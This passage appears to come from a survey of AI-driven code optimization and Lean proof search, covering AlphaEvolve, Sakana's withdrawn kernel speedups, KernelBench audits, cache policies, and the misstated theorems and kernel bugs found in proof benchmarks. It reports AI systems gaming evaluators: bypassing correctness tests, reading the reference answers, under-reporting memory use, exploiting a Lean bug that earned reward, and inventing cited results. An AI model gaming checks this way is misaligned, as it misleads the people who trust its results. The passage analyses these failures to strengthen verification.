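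Mankowitz and colleagues also reported that an exhaustive search had proved 17 instructions to be the minimum for three numbers. Neri found a version with 14, which uses a loop, and one with 15, which has no jumps and looks up each number's final position in a table. The exhaustive search evidently left out such programs, just as Massalin's had left out an instruction that shortened multiplication by 625. Neri also wrote a straightforward version that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. In six tests with different compilers and machines, it was 1.06 to 1.29 times faster. (AlphaDev's was the slower routine in the timing example above.)

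### AlphaEvolve inside Google

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns each job to a machine with enough free processors and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, those processors are stranded, because no other job fits. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for ranking the machines. If a job needs a fraction c of a machine's free processors and a fraction m of its free memory, the machine's score is

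−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg favors the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs two processors and 8 gigabytes. A machine with four processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, while one with eight processors and 10 gigabytes free scores −4.56. The rule prefers the first. The second would have been left with six processors and only 2 gigabytes for them to share.

During the search, a simulator scored candidate rules on past snapshots of Google's jobs and machines. The team then tested the chosen rule on recent snapshots that the search had not used. Google introduced it on all its machines, and later measurements agreed with the simulator. According to Novikov and colleagues, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average, and by May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year. Outsiders can't repeat that measurement, but it is the strongest evidence for any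 of AlphaEvolve's computing results because it covers the live system. The rule was also fairly safe to try because it only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. A bad rule could waste capacity but not put a job where it doesn't fit.

Google trains its Gemini models on its own AI chips, called TPUs. To multiply large matrices, a program splits them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing the tile size, scoring each candidate by its running time on real TPUs. The team collected matrix shapes from users, used half in the search and kept the other half for testing. The new rule made the multiplication routine 23% faster on average. Google put it into production and reports a 1% cut in Gemini's training time, which suggests the routine had taken up about a twentieth of that time. Google does not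 explain whether it timed whole training runs or calculated the 1% from the faster routine.

AlphaEvolve also edited a compiler's output for a GPU kernel that calculates attention, the step in which a language model weighs the relevance of different words. The edits made the kernel 32% faster in one configuration. Unlike changes to tile sizes, they could have made the calculation incorrect, so the evaluator compared every candidate with the original on random inputs. Experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. Google gives no figure for the edits' effect in live use.

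AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a new TPU, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. The software that turns such designs into logic gates had independently found the same saving, so the finished chip may have gained nothing from the search. In May 2026 Novikov and colleagues reported further uses, including a 20% cut in write amplification, the amount of data Google's Spanner database writes to storage for each unit it is asked to write. They did not describe how they measured the cut.

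### Faster calculation on encrypted data

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a server calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, but this takes 100 to 100,000 times the usual resources. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), Gorantala, Tong and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 100 TPUs to speed up two encryption schemes. Within 24 hours, it reduced the time for one scheme's main operation from 10 milliseconds to 4. Two operations in the other scheme became 1.31 and 1.18 times faster. The biggest single improvement came from deleting a conversion to 8-bit whole numbers, which was unnecessary because the values ran from 0 to 255 and their existing format could hold them exactly.

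For the first scheme, the evaluator encrypted random data, ran the candidate, decrypted the result and compared it with the right answer. For the second, it used a hidden set of encrypted inputs with known outputs. A search could also save time by weakening the encryption, so the evaluation setup rejected settings that fell below the standard level of security. Gorantala and colleagues timed whole operations because speeding up one part often makes little difference when moving data is the bottleneck.

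An equivalence checker would give a stronger guarantee than these tests, but Gorantala and colleagues say that checking this kind of code is an unsolved research problem. A programmer therefore reviews the best version before adding it to the library. Gorantala and colleagues report timings from the test chips but none from a live service.

### Sakana's withdrawn speedups

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, named after Nvidia's GPU programming platform. The system translates operations from PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, into GPU kernels and evolves faster versions. Sakana AI advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) listed speedups of 381 and 147 times for two operations, but the median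 over 250 tasks was only 1.34 times. The median was always the more believable figure because a few absurd values hardly affect it.

Sakana's system generated GPU kernels, which were scored on running time relative to PyTorch if their output passed a correctness test. The goal was code that would do the same work faster in real use. Sakana had already caught the system reusing answers from an earlier PyTorch run and discarded those results. But the system had also exploited weaknesses in the tasks and a memory flaw in the evaluator that let it avoid the correctness test in a number of cases.

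Outsiders found the problem because Sakana had published the GPU kernels. Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user who examined some of them. A TechCrunch report, reposted as Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, says another user measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed to a subtle bug in the code and said Sakana had missed a warning sign when it ran its benchmark twice and got very different results. Within days Sakana admitted the flaw, apologized, tightened the evaluator and promised a revised paper.

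That revision appeared in September 2025. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran their system on 200 of the benchmark's tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated, the average was 1.49 times. Some of the GPU kernels that passed the old tests had false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

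### Audits of a GPU kernel benchmark

Sakana's tasks came from KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, audited the benchmark in 2025 and used filters that removed 43 tasks. Some had correct answers so close to zero that a program returning only zeros could pass within the verifier's allowed error. Others had the same answer for every input. One of these converted n numbers into shares that add up to 1 and then averaged the shares, which always gives 1/n.

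Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes exploits that work even on a sound task. Some programs called the existing library instead of doing the work themselves. Some did nothing, and the evaluator read the reference program's answer, which was still in the same memory. Others did their work where the timer did not measure it.

The lab repaired many of the tasks and added an option to draw test inputs from several random distributions instead of only the usual bell curve. Lange and colleagues went further with their own benchmark, robust-kbench, which varies the sizes and starting values of the inputs, so a program that works for only one input size fails. It also measures time in several ways. On these tasks, their system's best speedups were about 2.5 times.

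Many KernelBench tasks also ran for only a few microseconds, so the fixed time for starting a GPU kernel made up much of the measurement. If starting takes 10 microseconds and a better program cuts the calculation from 4 microseconds to 1, the total falls only from 14 to 11, and a fourfold speedup is measured as 27%. The lab enlarged the short tasks and shrank the very long ones, aiming for 1 to 15 milliseconds each. One short task went from 0.013 milliseconds to 6.97.

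Arithmetic can expose some false speedups without any further tests. Multiplying two 4,096×4,096 matrices by the standard method takes about 137 billion operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most 990 trillion a second in the relevant number format, so the job needs at least 0.14 milliseconds. A program that reports less has skipped some of the work, or the timer is wrong. (A third possibility is a scheme like Strassen's.)

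These repairs were introduced together, so nobody knows how much each one reduces cheating. The lab warns that new exploits, often harder to detect, keep appearing after it fixes the known ones. It still recommends that a person inspect the top-scoring programs.

A genuine speedup can also become outdated when the software it was compared with improves. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares newer results with Sakana's archive of about 30,000 GPU kernels on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers chose the fastest archived kernel that was marked correct and that a review did not class as cheating or as merely calling PyTorch. They used Sakana's reported speedups, which were over PyTorch 2.5.1, but measured their own against a version of PyTorch 2.10. They also timed their programs differently, so the numbers are only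 roughly comparable.

### Cache policies that misreported their size

A *cache* keeps copies of some data in fast memory, and its policy decides what to remove when the memory is full. In *VULCAN*, a paper for an April 2027 conference, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 evolve such policies in libCacheSim, a simulator that replays recorded requests. They scored each policy by the share of requests that the cache could answer, and aimed to raise that share without using more memory.

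A cache policy stores notes about each item, such as when a program last used it, and reports their size to the simulator. Several evolved policies, including the best one, reported 16 bytes per item but used up to 40. The simulator relied on the reported size, so it admitted more items than would fit. When the notes take 40 bytes, the cache holds 21% too many items if each item is 100 bytes, and 0.6% too many if each is 4,096 bytes.

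After Dwivedula and colleagues fixed the policies by hand, the best one was still 1.2% to 13.66% better than FIFO, a simple policy that removes whatever has been in the cache longest, and about as good as several human designs. They also let a coding agent edit the simulator's code freely in ten runs. Four of the resulting policies changed internal counters that they were only supposed to read. Another freed the same memory twice, a bug that can crash a program, but the tests never triggered it.

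An obvious fix is to give the language model less to write. In one version, a standard policy picked eight items and the evolved function only chose which of them to remove. This produced no safety errors but left little room for improvement. When the standard policy was LRU, which removes the item that has gone unused the longest, the evolved version was 0.05% to 7.76% better than FIFO, compared with 0.04% to 7.53% for plain LRU.

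Vulcan, the next system Dwivedula and colleagues built, gives the language model more freedom. The model writes a function that ranks all the candidates using statistics such as averages and percentiles, while trusted code collects the statistics and manages the memory, so an evolved policy can't misreport the size of its notes. The function must be in a small language without pointers, recursion or unlimited loops, which guarantees that it finishes and does not corrupt memory. Some evolved policies cut cache misses by up to half compared with existing ones. However, a policy that meets these safety guarantees can still remove the wrong items.

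### New traces and live trials

A policy can also do well just because it suits the recorded requests. Dwivedula and colleagues ran 17 existing cache policies on 106 traces from different customers of a cloud service, and none was the best on even half of them. Specializing in one customer's workload is useful if that customer's future requests resemble the recorded ones, and checking this requires a later trace.

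Programming contests with hidden tests illustrate how much the choice of data can matter. On one contest problem, Pelleriti and colleagues found that OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610, although it had also improved on the public tests.

Errors in the simulator also affect scores on hidden data, so the last check has to be a live trial. Google's published account of the Borg rule describes testing on recent snapshots and then deployment to all its machines, but does not mention a trial on some of them first. Running the old and new rules side by side on similar groups of machines would separate the rule's effect from changes in the workload and limit the damage if the simulator were wrong. According to InfoQ (2026), when Google made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026, the software company JetBrains described a similar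 division of labor, in which the search narrows the options and engineers remain responsible for the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

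## Proof checkers as verifiers, 2024 to 2026

Most open problems in mathematics require a proof rather than a single object, so a search for solutions needs a verifier that can check proofs. The searches described here use the proof assistant Lean.

### Statements as types, proofs as terms

Every expression in Lean has a *type*. The number 3, for example, has the type Nat, for natural number. A statement is also a type, and any expression of that type is a proof of the statement. A proof is therefore an expression, or *term*, and checking it means working out its type and comparing that with the statement. *Lean*, a set of slides by the language's creator, Leonardo de Moura, has a two-line example:

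```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
example : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

This defines a natural number n as odd if there is a k such that n = 2k + 1, then proves that 3 is odd by taking k to be 1 and checking the equation by calculation. The term in angle brackets is a pair containing the number 1 and a proof that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. If someone changes the number to 2, the second part has to prove that 3 = 5, and Lean rejects it.

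People rarely write long terms by hand. They use *tactics*, commands that build the term step by step while Lean shows which goals remain. In the example, "decide" is a tactic that settles a statement by calculation. The slides also prove that the square of every odd number is odd. One tactic introduces an odd number 2k + 1, another supplies 2k² + 2k as the number that shows its square is odd, and a third does the remaining algebra:

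(2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

The finished term is a function that takes any number n and a proof that n is odd, and returns a proof that n² is odd, so a finite term can cover infinitely many cases.

The kernel then rechecks the proof term without relying on the tactics. A sound kernel rejects an invalid proof even if it came from a buggy tactic or a language model's guess. Acceptance guarantees that the formal statement has been proved, but not that it is the statement the author intended.

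### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a game, much as AlphaTensor treated matrix multiplication. A neural network takes the remaining goals as input, suggests tactics and estimates how far the proof is from completion. Lean runs the tactics and returns the new goals, and a tree search selects which branches to follow. If a tactic splits a goal into several, the search has to prove them all.

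The network needed many problems to practice on, and people had written far too few in Lean. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language, many of them in several versions, producing about 80 million formal statements. Mistranslations did little harm, because the system can usually still prove or disprove a mistranslated problem. Only proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted counted as successes, and the network learned from them before trying again.

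AlphaProof could not learn from a hard problem until it found a complete proof. It therefore generated large numbers of variants of such problems, such as special cases and generalizations, and trained on those. It learned techniques from the easier variants and could then use them on the original problem.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, bringing DeepMind's total to 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while the contestants had nine hours. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two newer Lean agents that each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

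### AlphaProof Nexus on open problems

In May 2026 DeepMind reported using Lean to search for proofs of open problems on a large scale, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026). The system, AlphaProof Nexus, starts from a Lean file that states a theorem, with the word "sorry" in place of the proof. Lean accepts "sorry" as a placeholder for any missing step, so the agent can write a sketch and fill in the gaps later. The agent may edit only marked parts of the file. If nobody knows whether a conjecture is true, one of those parts is for the answer, true or false.

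In the basic version, a language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) edits the sketch, and Lean tries to compile it and returns any error message to the model. The full version can also send individual gaps to AlphaProof, and it keeps a population of sketches as AlphaEvolve does with programs. Evolution needs a score, but Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, so Tsoukalas and colleagues had a cheaper model compare sketches and turned its rankings into Elo ratings, as used in chess. A bad rating can waste effort on a hopeless sketch, but Lean would still reject a false proof.

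Erdős problem 125, open since 1996, shows how the parts work together. It concerns sums of two numbers, one written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on) and the other with only those digits in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question is whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N gets. There are roughly N^1.13 pairs to add, which is more than N, so counting alone does not rule this out.

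The agent proved that the answer is no by using powers of 3 that are close to powers of 4, such as 3^5 = 243 and 4^4 = 256. The largest base-3 number of this kind below 243 is 121, and the largest base-4 one below 256 is 85. They add up to 206, so no number from 207 to 242 is a sum. The full proof repeats this thinning to push the share as close to zero as needed.

In the log that Tsoukalas and colleagues published, AlphaProof took ten minutes to prove three of the four gaps in the agent's first sketch but could not prove the main one. The agent split that gap into three smaller ones, and AlphaProof proved them all in under three minutes. The model's longest stretch of reasoning lasted five minutes, while the edits shown took three or four seconds each. Lean guided the search from the start, and checking does not seem to have been the bottleneck.

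| Problems | Tried | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems already stated in Lean | 353 | 9 |
| Conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences | 492 | 44 |
| Open problems in algebraic geometry | 4 | 2 |

Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars in computing. That figure excludes failed attempts, which could run for up to 3,000 rounds. If all 353 attempts had cost only $300 each, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution.

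The basic agent later solved the same nine problems. On six that Tsoukalas and colleagues compared in detail, the full version cost two to five times less on two and about twice as much on the other four. The basic agent had the advantage of being tried on problems that the full version had already solved. AlphaProof by itself solved none of the nine, and neither did the basic agent with smaller language models. The combination of a strong model and Lean's error messages seems to have mattered more than the evolutionary search.

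When the agent failed, its highest-rated sketches often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Telling the model not to do this did not stop it. Other sketches relied on "known results" that the model made up. The rating model ranked such sketches highly, but Lean did not accept them as proofs because they still had gaps.

The same tool can prove results that a numerical search suggests. On a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, a floating-point calculation suggested a counterexample, and the agent proved that it was one. In an optimization problem, the agent searched for an algorithm's settings and, at the same time, for a proof that they made it converge faster. The agents that designed quantum programs with Lean proofs worked similarly.

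### Disproving the polynomial Hirsch conjecture

Other searches first find a proof in ordinary mathematical language and then check it in Lean. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalized seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems in about 27,000 lines of Lean. An AI agent had found one of the original proofs without Lean, so in that case Lean only confirmed a finished argument.

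A checked proof was the only kind of automatic verification that could have settled the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture concerns *polytopes*, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges on the shortest route between its two most distant corners. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter never exceeds n − d, where n is the number of flat sides and d is the dimension. A cube reaches this limit, since 6 − 3 = 3 and its opposite corners are three edges apart.

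According to Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Francisco Santos disproved Hirsch's version in 2010 with a polyhedron whose diameter was 1.05 times the limit. One example was enough, and a computer can measure its diameter. The polynomial version is the weaker claim that some polynomial in n and d bounds the diameter of every polytope. No single example can disprove it, because a large enough polynomial always bounds that example's diameter. A disproof needs an infinite family of polytopes and an argument that their diameters outgrow every polynomial.

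An internal OpenAI model supplied both in a 57-page paper, which the company released with Lean proofs on November 24, 2026. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) places the result among many recent AI results on questions that Kalai had posed or studied. The result also matters for the simplex method, a standard linear programming algorithm that moves from corner to corner along a polytope's edges. On these polytopes, some of the algorithm's walks must be longer than any polynomial limit, whatever rule it uses to choose the next edge.

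Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not disclosed the computing time, the prompt or how much people steered the model. Lean confirmed the result, but without these details outsiders do not know whether it also guided the search or how long the check took.

A Lean proof may also cover only part of a paper. In December OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but the Lean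 proof does not cover that claim.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the statement that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. The zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper.

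*No. 035* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's account of months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. Alpöge and Claude developed the main ideas in ordinary mathematics, so Lean mainly served to confirm the argument. But Claude almost certainly relied on Lean's error messages while writing the code, since nobody writes millions of lines of correct Lean without compiling them.

Sutherland (2026) published the results of the check on the day of the release, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Two independent kernels accepted the exported 62-gigabyte proof. The first, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads (about 37 hours of processor time), and the second, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads (about three and a half hours). The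 search for the proof had taken months.

Lean's own kernel, which runs on a single thread, was still checking the exported file that evening. By the next day it had finished, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent programs had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Lean's mathlib library.

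The communities used several kernels because a bug in one is unlikely to be in all of them. Con-leche has a further safeguard, a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this formal proof assumes set theory is consistent, and that the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs. Breitner (2026) describes in *Riemann con leche* how con-leche grew out of a summer when AI models had become very good at finding kernel bugs.

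### What still makes formal proofs expensive

The Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy to check in one respect, because mathlib already defined the zeta function and experts had vetted the statement. Many other problems need new definitions. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard points to a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that takes more than 10,000 lines beyond mathlib. A recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. A person has to read those lines, even if a kernel can check the proof quickly.

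Gaps in mathlib also limit which theorems a search can prove. AlphaProof Nexus succeeded mostly in combinatorics, convex optimization and number theory, where the library is well developed. The three-dimensional Kakeya proof was within AlphaProof's reach for the same reason. AI can now write the missing definitions and theorems in bulk, but *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns that doing this hastily is more likely to cause lasting damage than merely to waste resources.

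Compiling large proofs also requires powerful computers. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Rechecking a compiled proof takes much less time, and con-leche can recheck all of mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

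Lean's checking speed matters more during a search than for a finished proof, where a few hours make little difference. A search agent has to wait for Lean on every attempt, and a slow check can rule out a correct idea. *h1* (2026) compares a newer prover with AlphaProof Nexus on six Erdős problems. On problem 125, all of the newer prover's attempts ran into Lean's time limits.

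## Misstated theorems and loopholes in proof checking

A Lean search can produce a false accept, wrongly counting a theorem as proved, in three ways. The formal statement may not match the intended theorem, so a valid proof establishes the wrong one. The software around the kernel may report success for a proof that the kernel never checked. Or the kernel itself may have a bug and accept an invalid proof.

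Misformalized statements are by far the most common problem. Auditors have found errors in about a third of one widely used benchmark and two-fifths of another. Lean users have found only a few invalid published proofs that got past the kernel, and the best-known kernel bug could be exploited only with specially written code.

### An odd perfect number in one line

A number is *perfect* if its divisors add up to twice the number. The divisors of 6 are 1, 2, 3 and 6, which add up to 12, so 6 is perfect. Mathematicians have asked for centuries whether an odd perfect number exists. Someone who wants to state in Lean that one does might require the sum of the divisors minus 2n to be 0:

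```
theorem odd_perfect :
    ∃ n : ℕ, Odd n ∧ (∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d) - 2 * n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, by decide, by decide⟩
```

The last line is a complete proof, with 3 as the odd perfect number. The divisors of 3 add up to 4, and 4 − 6 should be −2. But Lean requires every function to return a value of the right type for every input, and no natural number is negative, so subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Lean therefore evaluates 4 − 6 as 0 and accepts the proof. Any other odd number below 945 would work too, because its divisors add up to less than twice the number.

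The kernel has made no mistake here, because the theorem is true as written. The repair is to avoid the subtraction:

```
    ∃ n : ℕ, Odd n ∧ (∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d) = 2 * n
```

Lean now rejects the old proof because it would have to show that 4 equals 6. Testing the faulty formula on 3, which is not a perfect number, would have revealed the problem, but testing it on 6 would not, since 12 − 12 is 0 under either rule.

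Lean has similar conventions for other operations. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does taking the real square root of −1. Another common slip is to write "natural number" for "positive integer", which lets in 0. One problem in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, concerned a repeating sequence whose shortest period is N. The Lean version required that no number smaller than N be a period, but 0 always counts as one because every sequence matches itself when shifted by 0 places. No sequence could satisfy the condition, so the theorem was *vacuous*, and a prover could derive any conclusion from its assumptions.

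### What audits found

MiniF2F, which contains 488 problems at the level of school competitions, has long been a standard test for provers. According to *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), about 40% of its formal statements contained an error, and most of the problems were easier in Lean than their authors had intended. ProofNet contains 371 exercises from undergraduate textbooks. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports mistakes in 118 of them (32%). In each of three rounds, the auditors read every statement, ran a prover and checked whether its proofs exploited flaws in the statements, and searched for counterexamples.

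Automatic checkers can find some misstated theorems. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran such checkers on 13 versions of five benchmarks, with 10,318 statements in all. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings, most of them about arithmetic, such as a possible division by zero. Only 398 came with a certificate of a definite error, such as a counterexample. Half of those were axioms in a single benchmark, and several of the 13 versions are copies of one another, so 398 out of 10,318 is not an error rate.

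The checkers also missed most of the faults that people had found. They certified five in the original ProofNet, where the other audit found 118, and at most 13 in any version of miniF2F. A program can prove that a statement is false or vacuous, but it has no such test for a true statement that is easier than the exercise it came from.

Provers score too low when statements are impossible to prove and too high when statements are too weak. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and tested two provers that had solved none of the originals. One solved three of the corrected versions, and the other solved two. When the team tested provers on the repaired ProofNet, where many statements had been too weak, the scores fell.

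PutnamBench, a collection of problems from the Putnam competition, seems to have fewer errors, though there is less evidence. When it appeared, Tsoukalas (2024) warned that it probably contained mistakes and asked for corrections. He later compared 49 statements that a prover had solved with the original problems, and found two that were much too easy. That 4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because solved problems are more likely to include misstatements that made a problem easier and can't include statements that are false. Small error rates also matter more as provers improve. Logical Intelligence reports that its *Aleph prover* had solved 637 of the 672 problems by December 2025. If even ten of the remaining 35 were false as stated, no prover could solve more than 662.

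### Why open problems are the worst case

Suppose a list of 500 open problems includes ten that a misstatement has made trivial, and a prover can solve those ten and 1% of the others. It will produce about 15 accepted proofs, but only about five will be of the intended theorem. If the list instead contains 500 textbook exercises, with ten made trivial in the same way, and the prover can solve 90% of the others, about 98% of its accepted proofs will be of the intended theorem. At the same rate of misstatement, a larger share of accepted proofs will come from mistakes when the correctly stated problems are harder.

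Work with AI systems has exposed errors in the statements of several Erdős problems. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved problem 124 by itself, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that the formal statement was weaker than what Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Problem 56 was missing hypotheses, and problem 480 had a condition on the wrong variable, m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0.

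A suspiciously short proof is therefore one of the best signs that a theorem was misstated, but it helps only if someone reads the proof before announcing the result.

The choice of problems also affects the risk of misformalization. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses the 492 conjectures about number sequences that AlphaProof Nexus had been tried on, and rates their risk as relatively low because they need only whole numbers and elementary operations. This avoids long chains of definitions, but the subtraction trap arises with whole numbers. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems in Lean, puts the informal statement next to the formal one so that readers can compare them. It also includes solved variants of some problems. If a solved variant is unprovable or trivial under the same formal definitions, those definitions are probably wrong.

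### DeepSeek-Prover-V2's invalid proofs

In April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a prover that it had trained by rewarding proofs that passed its Lean check. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reported that the large version solved 49 of PutnamBench's 658 problems, and that a version about a hundredth the size solved 13 that the large one had not. The paper attributed those 13 solutions to a skill the small model had discovered in training, because its proofs often used library facts about the sizes of sets that the large model's proofs did not.

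In Lean Zulip's *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, a reader noticed within a day that the two Putnam proofs printed in the paper had not proved anything difficult. Both relied on a tactic that searches the library for a theorem that fits the goal. If the search fails, the tactic leaves a "sorry" in the gap, and Lean normally prints a warning. In the ten-month-old version of Lean that DeepSeek used, the warning could disappear in certain circumstances, which the facts about set sizes happened to create. Lean then dropped the theorem without sending it to the kernel. DeepSeek's verifier apparently relied on Lean's messages, so it counted the proof as correct.

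One forum member first thought the model had stumbled on the bug by coincidence, but he changed his mind after finding that the set-size facts triggered it. The model did not need to understand the bug to exploit it, because training made similar proofs more likely once a few had earned a reward.

Forum members identified three invalid proofs, two for Putnam problems and one from miniF2F's practice set. In a revised version of its paper, DeepSeek acknowledges that the small model used the bug on several Putnam problems. The main result barely changed. Tsoukalas rechecked all 49 proofs that DeepSeek submitted for PutnamBench, and they passed. The count fell to 47 only because of the two statements that were too easy.

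### Axioms, compiled code and redefined symbols

Lean lets anyone add an *axiom*, a statement that it accepts without proof. Lean's *Axioms* explains that the language provides three axioms of its own and tracks which axioms each proof uses. A false axiom makes every theorem provable. Even a harmless-looking axiom can undermine a benchmark, because if a file states a problem as an axiom, a prover can solve the problem by citing it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues counted 199 axiom problems in ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with its prover.

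Another shortcut is a tactic that settles a calculation by compiling it into machine code and running it. This is much faster than having the kernel do it, but the result depends on the whole compiler being correct, and compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements. Axiom Math notes that use of the tactic shows up as extra axioms.

A submission can also change what the theorem means. One member of the forum redefined the square root symbol and then proved "√2 = 2". The theorem looked right on the page, but because of the redefinition, Lean had recorded a different statement.

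In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean displaying blue checkmarks next to a nonsensical proof a few lines long. The cause was a fault in a low-level function for cutting up text, which affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The kernel's rules were sound. The security company found the fault while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6.

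### Kernel bugs in 2026

Kernel bugs are potentially the most serious because every Lean proof relies on the kernel. On July 22, 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could exploit the bug only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it could already use cruder attacks.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, always leads to 1. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, as did a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

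*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, in which skybrian excerpts the developers' account, explains how Lean's kernel and nanoda could both be wrong. The kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated bug made it accept the particular expression Kumar's proof used there. Someone had reported and fixed the nanoda bug a week before the Lean bug was found. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Lean's ordinary interface would have caught the bad definition, so the proof had to send it to the kernel directly. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the Lean bug report.

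The August release notes for version 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026) list five fixes for soundness bugs, including these two. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too.

### What each defense covers

| Defense | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the axioms a proof uses | Added axioms, leftover "sorry", trusted compiled code | Misformalized statements, kernel bugs |
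| Rechecking the compiled file with the kernel | Proofs in the file that the kernel never checked | Theorems missing from the file, kernel bugs |
| Using an independent kernel | A bug in only one of the kernels | Bugs in both, misformalized statements |
| Comparing the theorem with a trusted copy | Missing or altered theorems, redefined symbols | Errors in the trusted copy |
| Proving the negation, or a contradiction from the hypotheses | False and vacuous statements | Statements that are true but too easy |
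| Proving known cases (sanity lemmas) | Definitions that give wrong answers in those cases | Errors that those cases do not involve |
| Expert review | Any difference in meaning that the expert notices | Whatever the expert overlooks |

DeepSeek's invalid proofs show why one defense is not enough. According to Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, compiling the file would not have revealed the bug. Rechecking the compiled file with the kernel would also have missed it, because the theorem was never in that file. Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms would have exposed the bug, but only because it would have reported that no such theorem existed. While investigating, a forum member found a separate bug in that command. In a newer version of Lean, it reported no axioms for a false statement whose "proof" was a "sorry".

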